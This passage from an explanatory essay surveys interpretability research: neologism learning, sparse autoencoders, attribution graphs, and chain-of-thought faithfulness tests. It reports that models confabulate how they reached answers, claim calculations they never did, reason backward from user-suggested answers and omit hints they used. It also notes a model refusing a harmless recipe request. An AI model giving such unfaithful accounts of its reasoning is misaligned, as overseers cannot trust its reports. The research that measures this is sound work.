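Guessing evenly among the nine numbers gives a 69 per cent chance of finding the right one within 10 guesses, and over 99 per cent within 40. Without the new word, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7. If it had guessed only those two, its chance could never have exceeded 22 per cent, however many guesses it made. Its actual chance after 100 guesses was about 20 per cent, and the new word raised it substantially. This is a toy problem that a random number generator would solve, but the word was trained on general questions and still worked on a task unlike its training examples.

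Hewitt and colleagues tried to learn something from the model only in the experiment with good_M. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and scored its own work from 1 to 5. For each instruction, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The researchers then asked for responses that were "extremely good_M" or "extremely not good_M". Gemma gave the first group an average score of 3.8 and the second 3.2, though its strong tendency to give 4s may have narrowed the difference. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, it refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe.

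The refusal suggests that Gemma treats refusing to answer as part of a bad response. But Hewitt and colleagues had already noticed from the scores that Gemma marked responses down for refusing or for disagreeing with the question, even when the responses were right to do so. The researchers do not report scores for the same requests using the ordinary word "good", so it is hard to know whether good_M captured anything peculiar to Gemma.

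### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, looked for a quicker way to find out what a new word means. They trained words on a newer Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and asked the model to explain them. The training data used the words only in requests such as "Give me a ~wrong answer", followed by suitable responses. (The label after the tilde is for human readers, and the model receives only the word's embedding.) Gemma still described the responses that ~wrong produces as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

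To check such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues put them in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. The score is how far the description moves the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples, as a share of the whole gap. One new word stood for single-sentence answers. Its training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, while Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9. When asked for synonyms of the word, Gemma included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences, which closes (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65 per cent, of the gap. The request also worked on Gemini, a different model, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it looks odd to people but has a consistent effect on models.

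For longer glosses, they put twelve questions about each word to Gemma and had Gemini condense the answers into one instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long gloss | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
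| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long glosses produced the intended behaviour nearly as well as the new words, but they were less reliable as descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues trained the wrong-answer word on examples generated by an instruction to answer incorrectly. The gloss for that word is an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. It scored higher for wrongness than the word did, since gibberish is not a correct answer, but someone who relied on it would expect nonsense from a word trained on ordinary errors. Plug-in evaluation missed this because it measured only how wrong the answers were.

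Gemini may also have inferred parts of the glosses itself. When asked to describe flattery answers, Gemma once called them robotic and overly formal, but in other replies it praised the questioner's brilliance, and Gemini could have inferred the meaning from that praise. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the "like" word, whose gloss may reflect how often Gemma used "like" rather than its descriptions of the word.

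Some of the synonyms seem to be left over from the words used to initialize the embeddings. Gemma gave "small", "tiny" and "little" for the wrong-answer word, and "solitary", "lone" and "single" for the "like" word. The researchers had started both embeddings from "single". For the short-answer word, which they started from "accurate", the list included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". When Gemma produced "lack", a synonym that had a real effect, it also produced a confabulated etymology in which the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Park and colleagues got more sensible results from Mistral 7B, which listed "childlike" and "simple" for a word that produces answers suited to young children, but its fuller descriptions sometimes contained made-up words, such as "poornessily".

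### Concepts that began in English

All seven concepts in the table began as English instructions to a stronger model, such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible", so a successful English gloss only recovers the meaning of the original instruction. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites the glosses as evidence that models can explain a new word even when its meaning is unfamiliar to people, but the experiments don't show this.

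English also did well in direct comparisons. On five somewhat harder concepts, such as references to islands, Hewitt and colleagues scored Gemma's responses from 0 to 2. The new words averaged 1.79, and the English descriptions used to generate their training examples averaged 1.82. Park and colleagues found that a plain instruction closed 94.8 per cent of the gap for short answers, against 95.5 per cent for a new word. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 85.7 per cent and the new word 69.2 per cent. These results don't refute the case for new words, because English can already express concepts like "short".

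A word called "likely" came closer to a machine concept. It refers to answers that Gemini gives a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, the examples worked better, by 92 per cent to 74. "Likely" can be defined in one English sentence, but the definition would not help most people pick the likelier of two answers, so English might fail for this kind of concept. Hewitt and colleagues report no description of it by Gemma, so it is unclear whether Gemma could have explained the pattern in terms that people can use.

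Attempts to combine new words as freely as "house" and "boat" have had mixed results. When Hewitt and colleagues trained each new word with a single phrasing, requests with two new words scored 52 per cent. When they varied the phrasing, the score rose to 76 per cent. In Park and colleagues' experiment, adding the new word for short answers to a request for a child-friendly answer cut the child-friendliness score from 69 per cent to 23 per cent.

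Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models can recognise what a new word refers to as well as act on it. In a pilot with two small models, they trained some words only through requests for a certain kind of answer, as Hewitt and colleagues had done. These words failed tests of recognition and comparison in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained with questions such as "Which trajectory contains more of this?" generally passed. In their main experiments, they used such questions to train a word on reckless advice about extreme sports. Three larger models could recognise the behaviour and compare examples of it almost perfectly, but they explained the word poorly. Of 90 one-word answers, Qwen gave "imbalance" 24 times and "risky" 4 times, Gemma's most common answer was "understand", and OLMo's was "entity". An auditor who relied on these answers would learn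 almost nothing from Gemma or OLMo. A model may therefore be able to use a concept that it can't put into English, even when the concept is as familiar to people as recklessness.

### Whether the user learns anything

The main objection to neologism learning is that a word can control a model without conveying anything to the person who uses it. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trains new tokens purely to make a model better at particular skills, and the tokens can do this even if nobody knows what they mean. Similarly, a user who types Good_M gets responses that Gemma scores more highly, but may not know why.

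Hewitt and colleagues say that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as how to control the model. The light switch also meets that standard, but their own illustration requires more. They say that if good_M matched the human idea of a good answer except for length, a person could ask for good_M answers that are also short. The person would know to add this only if they already understood how good_M differs from "good".

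The best reply is that people learn most words by using them, and a word that works on the model gives them something to practise with. A learner could ask for a good_M answer on any subject, then for one that is not good_M, and compare them. Park and colleagues found that "~kidmode", "not ~kidmode" and "anti-~kidmode" produced steadily more technical answers, and such contrasts help someone see where a concept begins and ends. With the training that Africa and Holmes used, the learner could also write a new example and ask the model whether it fits. The grandmasters could not test their guesses about AlphaZero's concepts this way. The word would let the learner work from examples and end up with direct access to the concept.

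This answers the objection in principle, but neither of the papers that introduced the method tested whether people learn anything from the words. A version of the hotel-review trial could test this. One group would practise with a word trained on that concept, while another spent the same amount of time reading the best English explanation available. If the first group then sorted new texts better, they would have learned something from the word that the explanation left out. If both groups did equally well, English would have been enough for that concept.

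## Reading features and circuits inside the model

To train a new word, Hewitt and colleagues first had to collect examples of the concept it would stand for, which is impossible for a concept nobody has noticed. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split activations into features, don't need such examples.

An SAE has two parts. In the standard form that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, an encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those amounts:

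z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction, the two b terms are learned offsets, and f sets weak strengths to zero. If f zeroes everything below 3, the half-disappointed, half-hedging feature in the hotel example has strength 5 on the review and 0 on the activation (1, 1, 6), because the dot product there is 1.4.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the loss given earlier, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, in which λ sets how heavily the use of features is penalised. If λ is 1, reconstructing (4, 3, 2) exactly, with 5 of φ and 2 of the third axis, gives a loss of 7. Leaving out the third axis gives 4 for the error and 5 for φ, or 9. If λ is 5, the exact reconstruction gives 35 and the one without the third axis gives 4 + 25 = 29, so the SAE drops the third axis and doesn't explain that part of the activation. Using fewer features therefore increases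 the error, and researchers choose the balance by setting λ.

Training an SAE on a small model takes fairly little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in the loss rewards readable features. Researchers hope that the few directions needed to rebuild an activation will be the model's own concepts.

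Korznikov and colleagues tested this hope on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs dictionaries of the correct size. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions and the best recovered 43 per cent, almost all of them common ones. Concepts in real models may be arranged in ways that make them easier to recover than these random directions. Still, the result suggests that an SAE can rebuild activations well and miss most of the concepts in them, especially the rare ones.

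### From features to a circuit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing how a model gets from one active feature to the next, which a list of active features doesn't show. The method was developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. While an SAE reconstructs an activation from that same activation, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, again using only a few active features. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each feature reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

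The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers. On prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions, the best replacement for an 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers copy the original's attention patterns into the replacement and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the MLP layer. This corrected version always gives the original's output, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

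With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

A = a × w

Here a is the strength of the earlier feature and w is the weight of its connection to the later one. To use invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.5, while a "say a capital" feature has strength 5 and connects to the same feature with weight 0.3. Their effects are 2 and 1.5. If error terms add another 0.5, the "say Austin" feature receives 4 in total, of which the features account for 3.5. An attribution graph shows all these effects as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words.

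Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove those with little influence on the answer. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate "say Austin". The other is a shortcut that skips Texas, which the model could have memorised from a similar sentence.

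The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku answer with something other than a capital.

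They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

In this test, Lindsey and colleagues changed numbers in the model and looked at its answer, which would have been the same whether they had called the features "Lone Star State" or "group 12". If the features had tracked something else about Dallas, such as its football team, the swap would probably not have produced the capital of another state. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't fit them to the results. Šekrst and Geld, who criticise explanations that people can check only through their own text, treat the Dallas case as the best available standard.

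The swap leaves some doubt about what the "California" features represent, because features that meant "the answer is Sacramento" would have produced the same result. Putting the swapped-in features into a question about a state's largest city would separate the two readings. If they represent California, the model should answer Los Angeles. The researchers also held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed some of the predicted effects on other features. They therefore regard the model's actual answers as the most important evidence.

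The method can also produce results that contradict researchers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to write rhyming couplets by improvising until the last word of a line. When the first line ended in "grab it", they instead found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line began. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and with "green" when they added that concept. Such surprises are some protection against confirmation bias. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

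### Naming the features

Haiku's Texas features had no label until researchers looked at the passages that activated them, saw what the passages had in common and chose the word "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues found features easiest to label in early layers, where a feature may respond to a single word, and in late layers, where it may make the model more likely to output one. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and were harder to label. The researchers sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

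The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to label them, so language models write most labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure. For each feature, a model reads up to ten of the excerpts that activate it most, plus some that activate it less, and writes a one-sentence description. A different model then receives only the description and new excerpts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The score is the chance that the second model ranks a random active excerpt above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

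In an older and stricter test, a model predicts a feature's strength on every word from its label, and the label's score is how well those predictions correlate with the real strengths. OpenAI researchers used this test in 2023 to score labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, according to Feldhus and Kopf. They add that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label.

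### How a wrong label gets a high score

Suppose a model labels the hotel-review feature "disappointment". The test has 50 excerpts that activate the feature, of which 40 express disappointment and 10 are weather forecasts that hedge about rain. It also has 50 random excerpts that don't activate the feature, only one of which expresses disappointment. Someone who uses the label to predict which excerpts activate the feature gets 40 + 49 = 89 of the 100 right. If the test instead pairs the same 50 activating excerpts with 50 angry complaints that express disappointment but don't activate the feature, that person gets only 40 right, although neither the feature nor the label has changed.

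The label failed because it named something that usually accompanies the feature. Šekrst and Geld explain that a prediction test can't distinguish such a correlate from what the direction represents, so a label with a high score may fail on different data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes the test harder by including excerpts that activate a similar feature but not the one in question. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) addresses structural shortcuts in the test data, which could let a label score well regardless of its content.

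Experts make the same mistake. From examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to represent sums ending in 5. When they checked it against every possible two-digit addition problem, they found that it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could catch the error only because two-digit addition has a complete list of cases, and nobody has such a list for refusal or deception.

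A feature can also be narrower than its label. Haiku has many features that seem to mean "say 'during'", but when the researchers wrote twelve prompts that it completes with that word, no single feature was active on all twelve. Hewitt and colleagues expect this kind of near match between human and machine concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about what high scores mean. They trained SAEs on real models while holding parts of the SAEs at or near random values. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the patterns of text that activate each feature were random. In a third, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. If high scores show that an SAE has found the model's concepts, all three versions should score much worse than normal SAEs.

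| Test | Normal SAE | SAE with random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rebuilt activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are so small that a label score of 0.9 is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model. However, the constrained SAEs still learned something. When the directions were fixed, training could still determine which texts activated them. When the directions could move, they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, but one that started at right angles to a real concept could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. The result shows that the usual tests are weak, but not that normal SAEs find nothing.

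An average label score can also mislead because it counts rare and common features equally. Suppose a dictionary has 95 features with clear labels, each active on one text in 1,000, and 5 that nobody can interpret, each active on every second text. The average score is high, but over 96 per cent of the features active on a typical text are uninterpretable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore suggest weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

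Newer tests are more demanding. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Serbian, which is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, to check whether labels for a Gemma model's features hold when only the script changes. If a feature tracks meaning, its label should apply in both scripts. It may not, because earlier work cited in the paper found that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of vision models with concepts that people have marked in images. It checks the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, which rules out many attributes that merely correlate with the concept. Dictionaries of moderate size gave the most interpretable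 features.

Researchers also try to remove bad labels before using them. *SAEVerbalizer*, which trains a model to write labels, uses a filter that is strict about vague descriptions, such as "important words", and rejects features whose examples mix unrelated meanings. This filtering leaves better labels but may also discard concepts that English describes badly. For example, a feature that responds to job references, rejection letters and rain forecasts could easily look like a mixture of unrelated meanings.

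### What the graphs leave out

The Haiku transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, even with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token. On one sample prompt for the smaller model, researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer back to the prompt through features alone. The rest passed through error terms, which nobody can interpret. The score was 80 per cent on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained steps. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports scores of 61.7 and 90.2 per cent on these measures for its best design, tested on 100 prompts. The set-ups differ, so the higher scores don't reliably show progress, but a large share of the influence is still unexplained.

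The errors are also unevenly spread. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling, but the researchers couldn't trace why it refused because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. Auditors often want to understand unusual prompts like this one.

Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to text following that letter, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They found many cases where this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

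Even a complete graph could describe the wrong mechanism. Šekrst and Geld note that two mechanisms with the same outputs would look equally faithful when judged by those outputs. They compare studying the replacement model to studying a laboratory animal to learn about another species. Ameisen and colleagues measured how the corrected replacement differs from the original model by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

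Making a graph easier to read can make it less faithful to the model. When a model completes an analogy about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately at each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in a long chain. A cross-layer transcoder collapses repeated steps like these into a few features. If the model does use the chain, the shorter explanation is less faithful.

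Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each prompt takes three hours, whether or not the attempt succeeds, each satisfying account takes about twelve hours of work on average. The method in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

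### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They had reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already beat simpler methods at some useful task. They tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data.

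Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the SAE's rebuilt activations than on the originals, so the SAE had apparently lost relevant information.

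Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma, the model they studied, may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. The SAE could then be working correctly, while the probe combines many of the model's concepts into a human one. In a discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, one participant similarly wrote that the negative results are consistent with SAEs capturing the model's ontology "and not the things we want". If this is right, SAEs are useful to people who want direct access to the model's concepts but less useful to an auditor who needs an answer about harm. But the test can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the SAE failed to learn the concept.

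The DeepMind team found one clear use for SAE features, which quickly revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) weakens even this point, because simple methods without SAEs found such accidental patterns about as well. The same participant in the discussion objected that testing every concept at one layer was unfair to SAEs, because a few features might capture a concept well at another layer.

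AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly that nobody can compress a model of terabytes into a paragraph without losing the edge cases where risks often arise. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach its author works on. This is a serious objection to explaining a whole model in English. It has less force against the Dallas experiment, in which researchers explained one answer and correctly predicted what would change it. Potts, who defends interpretability research, concedes that as of August 2025 he could not point to a success story in safety.

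The best defence of SAEs is that critics have tested them on the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs may be worse than other tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This explains much of the evidence, since a probe needs labelled examples, which researchers can supply for harmful prompts but not for a concept nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to help with debugging mysterious failures and never claimed that they are useless.

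However, the defence makes checking harder. Researchers looking for a known concept can compare the result with labelled examples, but no such examples exist for unknown concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that partly random features can look nearly as readable as normal ones. Anyone claiming to have discovered a concept therefore needs to show that it reappears when the SAE is retrained, that changing it has the predicted effect and that a simpler search would have missed it.

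By 2026, critics and defenders of SAEs disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both could accept using probes, which take much less compute, for concepts that people can already label, and SAEs for exploring what else a model contains. They still disagreed about how often that exploration finds anything real and how much effort it deserves.

### Models built around named concepts

Developers can force a model to use concepts that already have names, instead of labelling its features after training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which named concepts are present in its input and then makes its decision from those predictions alone, so the explanation is part of the calculation. For example, a bird classifier might have to detect yellow legs and blue wings before it could answer "barn swallow".

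Experts may choose unsuitable concepts, though, and the model's concept scores can carry extra information through the bottleneck. Suppose the model scores "yellow legs" at 0.9 for swallows and 0.8 for another yellow-legged bird. The final stage can use the difference to tell the birds apart, but a person reading "yellow legs" would never notice it. Researchers call this information leakage.

MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a version that starts from the model's own concepts. An SAE extracts features from a trained vision model, a language model names them, and the researchers restrict the vision model to the named concepts when it makes predictions. To limit leakage, they allow at most five concepts per prediction. On tasks such as identifying bird species and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than other bottleneck models but less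 accurate than models without a bottleneck. Some of the lost accuracy may come from concepts that the names fail to capture, and the rest from mistakes in the labels or the limit of five concepts.

Guide Labs, a company that builds such systems, claims to have extended the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company's co-founder Adebayo (2024) writes in *Interpretable Intelligence*, a post updated in March 2026, that the model splits every prediction into contributions from about 33,000 concepts that people defined, 100,000 that the model discovered in training, and a remainder. The company says that the model performs about as well as models trained on 1.5 to 7 times more data, and that suppressing certain concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80 to 29 per cent.

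These are a vendor's figures, and Adebayo cites no independent test of them. The weights and code are public, so outside researchers could test them. They should measure how much of each prediction goes through the remainder, because a model that relied on it heavily would be no easier to read than an ordinary one. They should also check the discovered concepts, which make up about three quarters of the total and include British spelling and broken Unicode. Nobody defined these concepts in advance, so someone has to label them afterwards, as with an SAE. Adebayo calls reverse-engineering ordinary models "reading tea leaves", but building concepts into a model removes the labelling problem only for the concepts that people supplied.

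### Handling the representations

People can also work with a model's internals instead of reading someone else's summary. Ameisen and colleagues built an interface in which researchers click on a feature, read the examples that activate it, follow its connections and group it with others. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface takes some time to learn. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of openly available models, and anyone can now create and explore these graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

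In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) wants to let people who aren't interpretability researchers study a model's internals. She argues that explanation alone doesn't produce understanding, and that scientists who use language models to read papers should be able to examine how a model processes the text. In her proposed interface, a reader would select a word, follow how the model's representation of it changes from layer to layer, and write notes on the changes, as people do in the margins of a book.

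This is direct access in a fairly strong sense, because readers could form their own ideas about a representation before seeing a label. Those ideas could also be wrong, since moving a word through a model's layers may feel informative even if the reader learns nothing true. Notes in the margin are no less prone to this problem than automatic labels. Benabdallah's project is still at the design stage. A trial could test whether people who used the interface predict the model's answers to new texts better than people who spent the same time reading labels.

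## The model's own account of its reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas experiment, correctly gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When researchers at Anthropic asked how it got the answer, it described the method schoolchildren learn, writing that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers had also traced the circuit behind the same answer, and Anthropic reports that Haiku had instead used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined the two.

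In the traced example, the estimate was about 92. Separately, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated features for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

| What Haiku wrote | What the researchers found inside |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | Features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" lead to "ends in 5" |
| Carry the 1 | No sign of carrying |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A rough estimate of the whole sum, near 92 |

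Haiku's account of the last digit is roughly right, and the rest looks like confabulation. An intervention could make this more certain. The researchers tried one on a journal citation in which the model had to work out that the year was 1995. When they replaced the features for 6 and 9 with features for 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998. This confirms that the features affect the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. For 36 + 59, swapping in features for numbers ending in 2 and 1 would be a better test. With nothing to carry, the school method would give 83, whereas combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93.

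Haiku could have written "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately," so the limits of English didn't cause this error. Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance. Nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method. Haiku's reply is a good justification of the answer, but it doesn't describe how Haiku reached 95.

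Other models use even less familiar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that the models represent numbers as a generalized helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A point on a spring has a position along its length and a position within its turn. If a spring turned once every ten numbers, then 6, 16 and 26 would line up, and moving nine steps from any of them would lead to a number ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by manipulating the helix with an algorithm they call "Clock". A model that imitates people's explanations of addition won't mention this helix, because people don't explain addition that way.

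### Writing the steps before the answer

Haiku explained its sum after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps would have been part of the text it used to produce the answer, and could have affected that answer. Reasoning models do write out their steps first, in a chain of thought that can run to thousands of words.

A chain of thought can still misdescribe what the model is doing. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku's written steps matched its internals, which included features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't easily calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the researchers found no trace of any calculation. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4, and the circuit showed that Haiku worked backwards from it. The last step was to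 multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written steps changed to reach the new one, whereas in the square-root problem a different suggestion didn't change the result.

Someone who read only the text would see an ordinary calculation in all of these cases. The researchers could tell the cases apart, but they already had a good guess about what they would find, which an auditor often lacks.

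### How often models mention a planted hint

Tracing circuits is too slow to show how common such cases are, so researchers use a cheaper test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

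Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether models acknowledge using hints, which Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer before, and an answer key in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account is no more trustworthy than a brief one. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, increased the use of hints, the models mentioned using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

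This test needs no access to the model's internals, because the researchers inserted the hint themselves. It only detects whether the explanation omits that hint, and doesn't check the rest of the reasoning. A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance. Counting those cases as omissions makes the measured rate of mentioning the hint too low, because the hint had no influence to report.

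Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints changed an answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to a model's size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

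The definition matters a great deal. Young scored the same transcripts in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any transcript with certain keywords as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
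| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always used words associated with the expert, but the stricter judge often found that the reasoning didn't treat the expert's opinion as a reason for the answer. If the reasoning says "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B" and then derives B in a way that looks independent, a reader learns that the model registered the professor's opinion, but not that the answer would have been different without it.

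Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time and in their answers 28.6 per cent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

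### When the reasoning has to be on the page

In most of these tests, the model could use the hint without writing anything down. Copying an answer from the metadata requires no intermediate steps. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is much more informative when the model needs it. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, it has to write down the intermediate steps, and people can read them.

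Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly without a hint. The simple hint was a wrong answer in the metadata. The complex hint was a formula that the model had to solve to get the wrong answer, such as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and gives option C.

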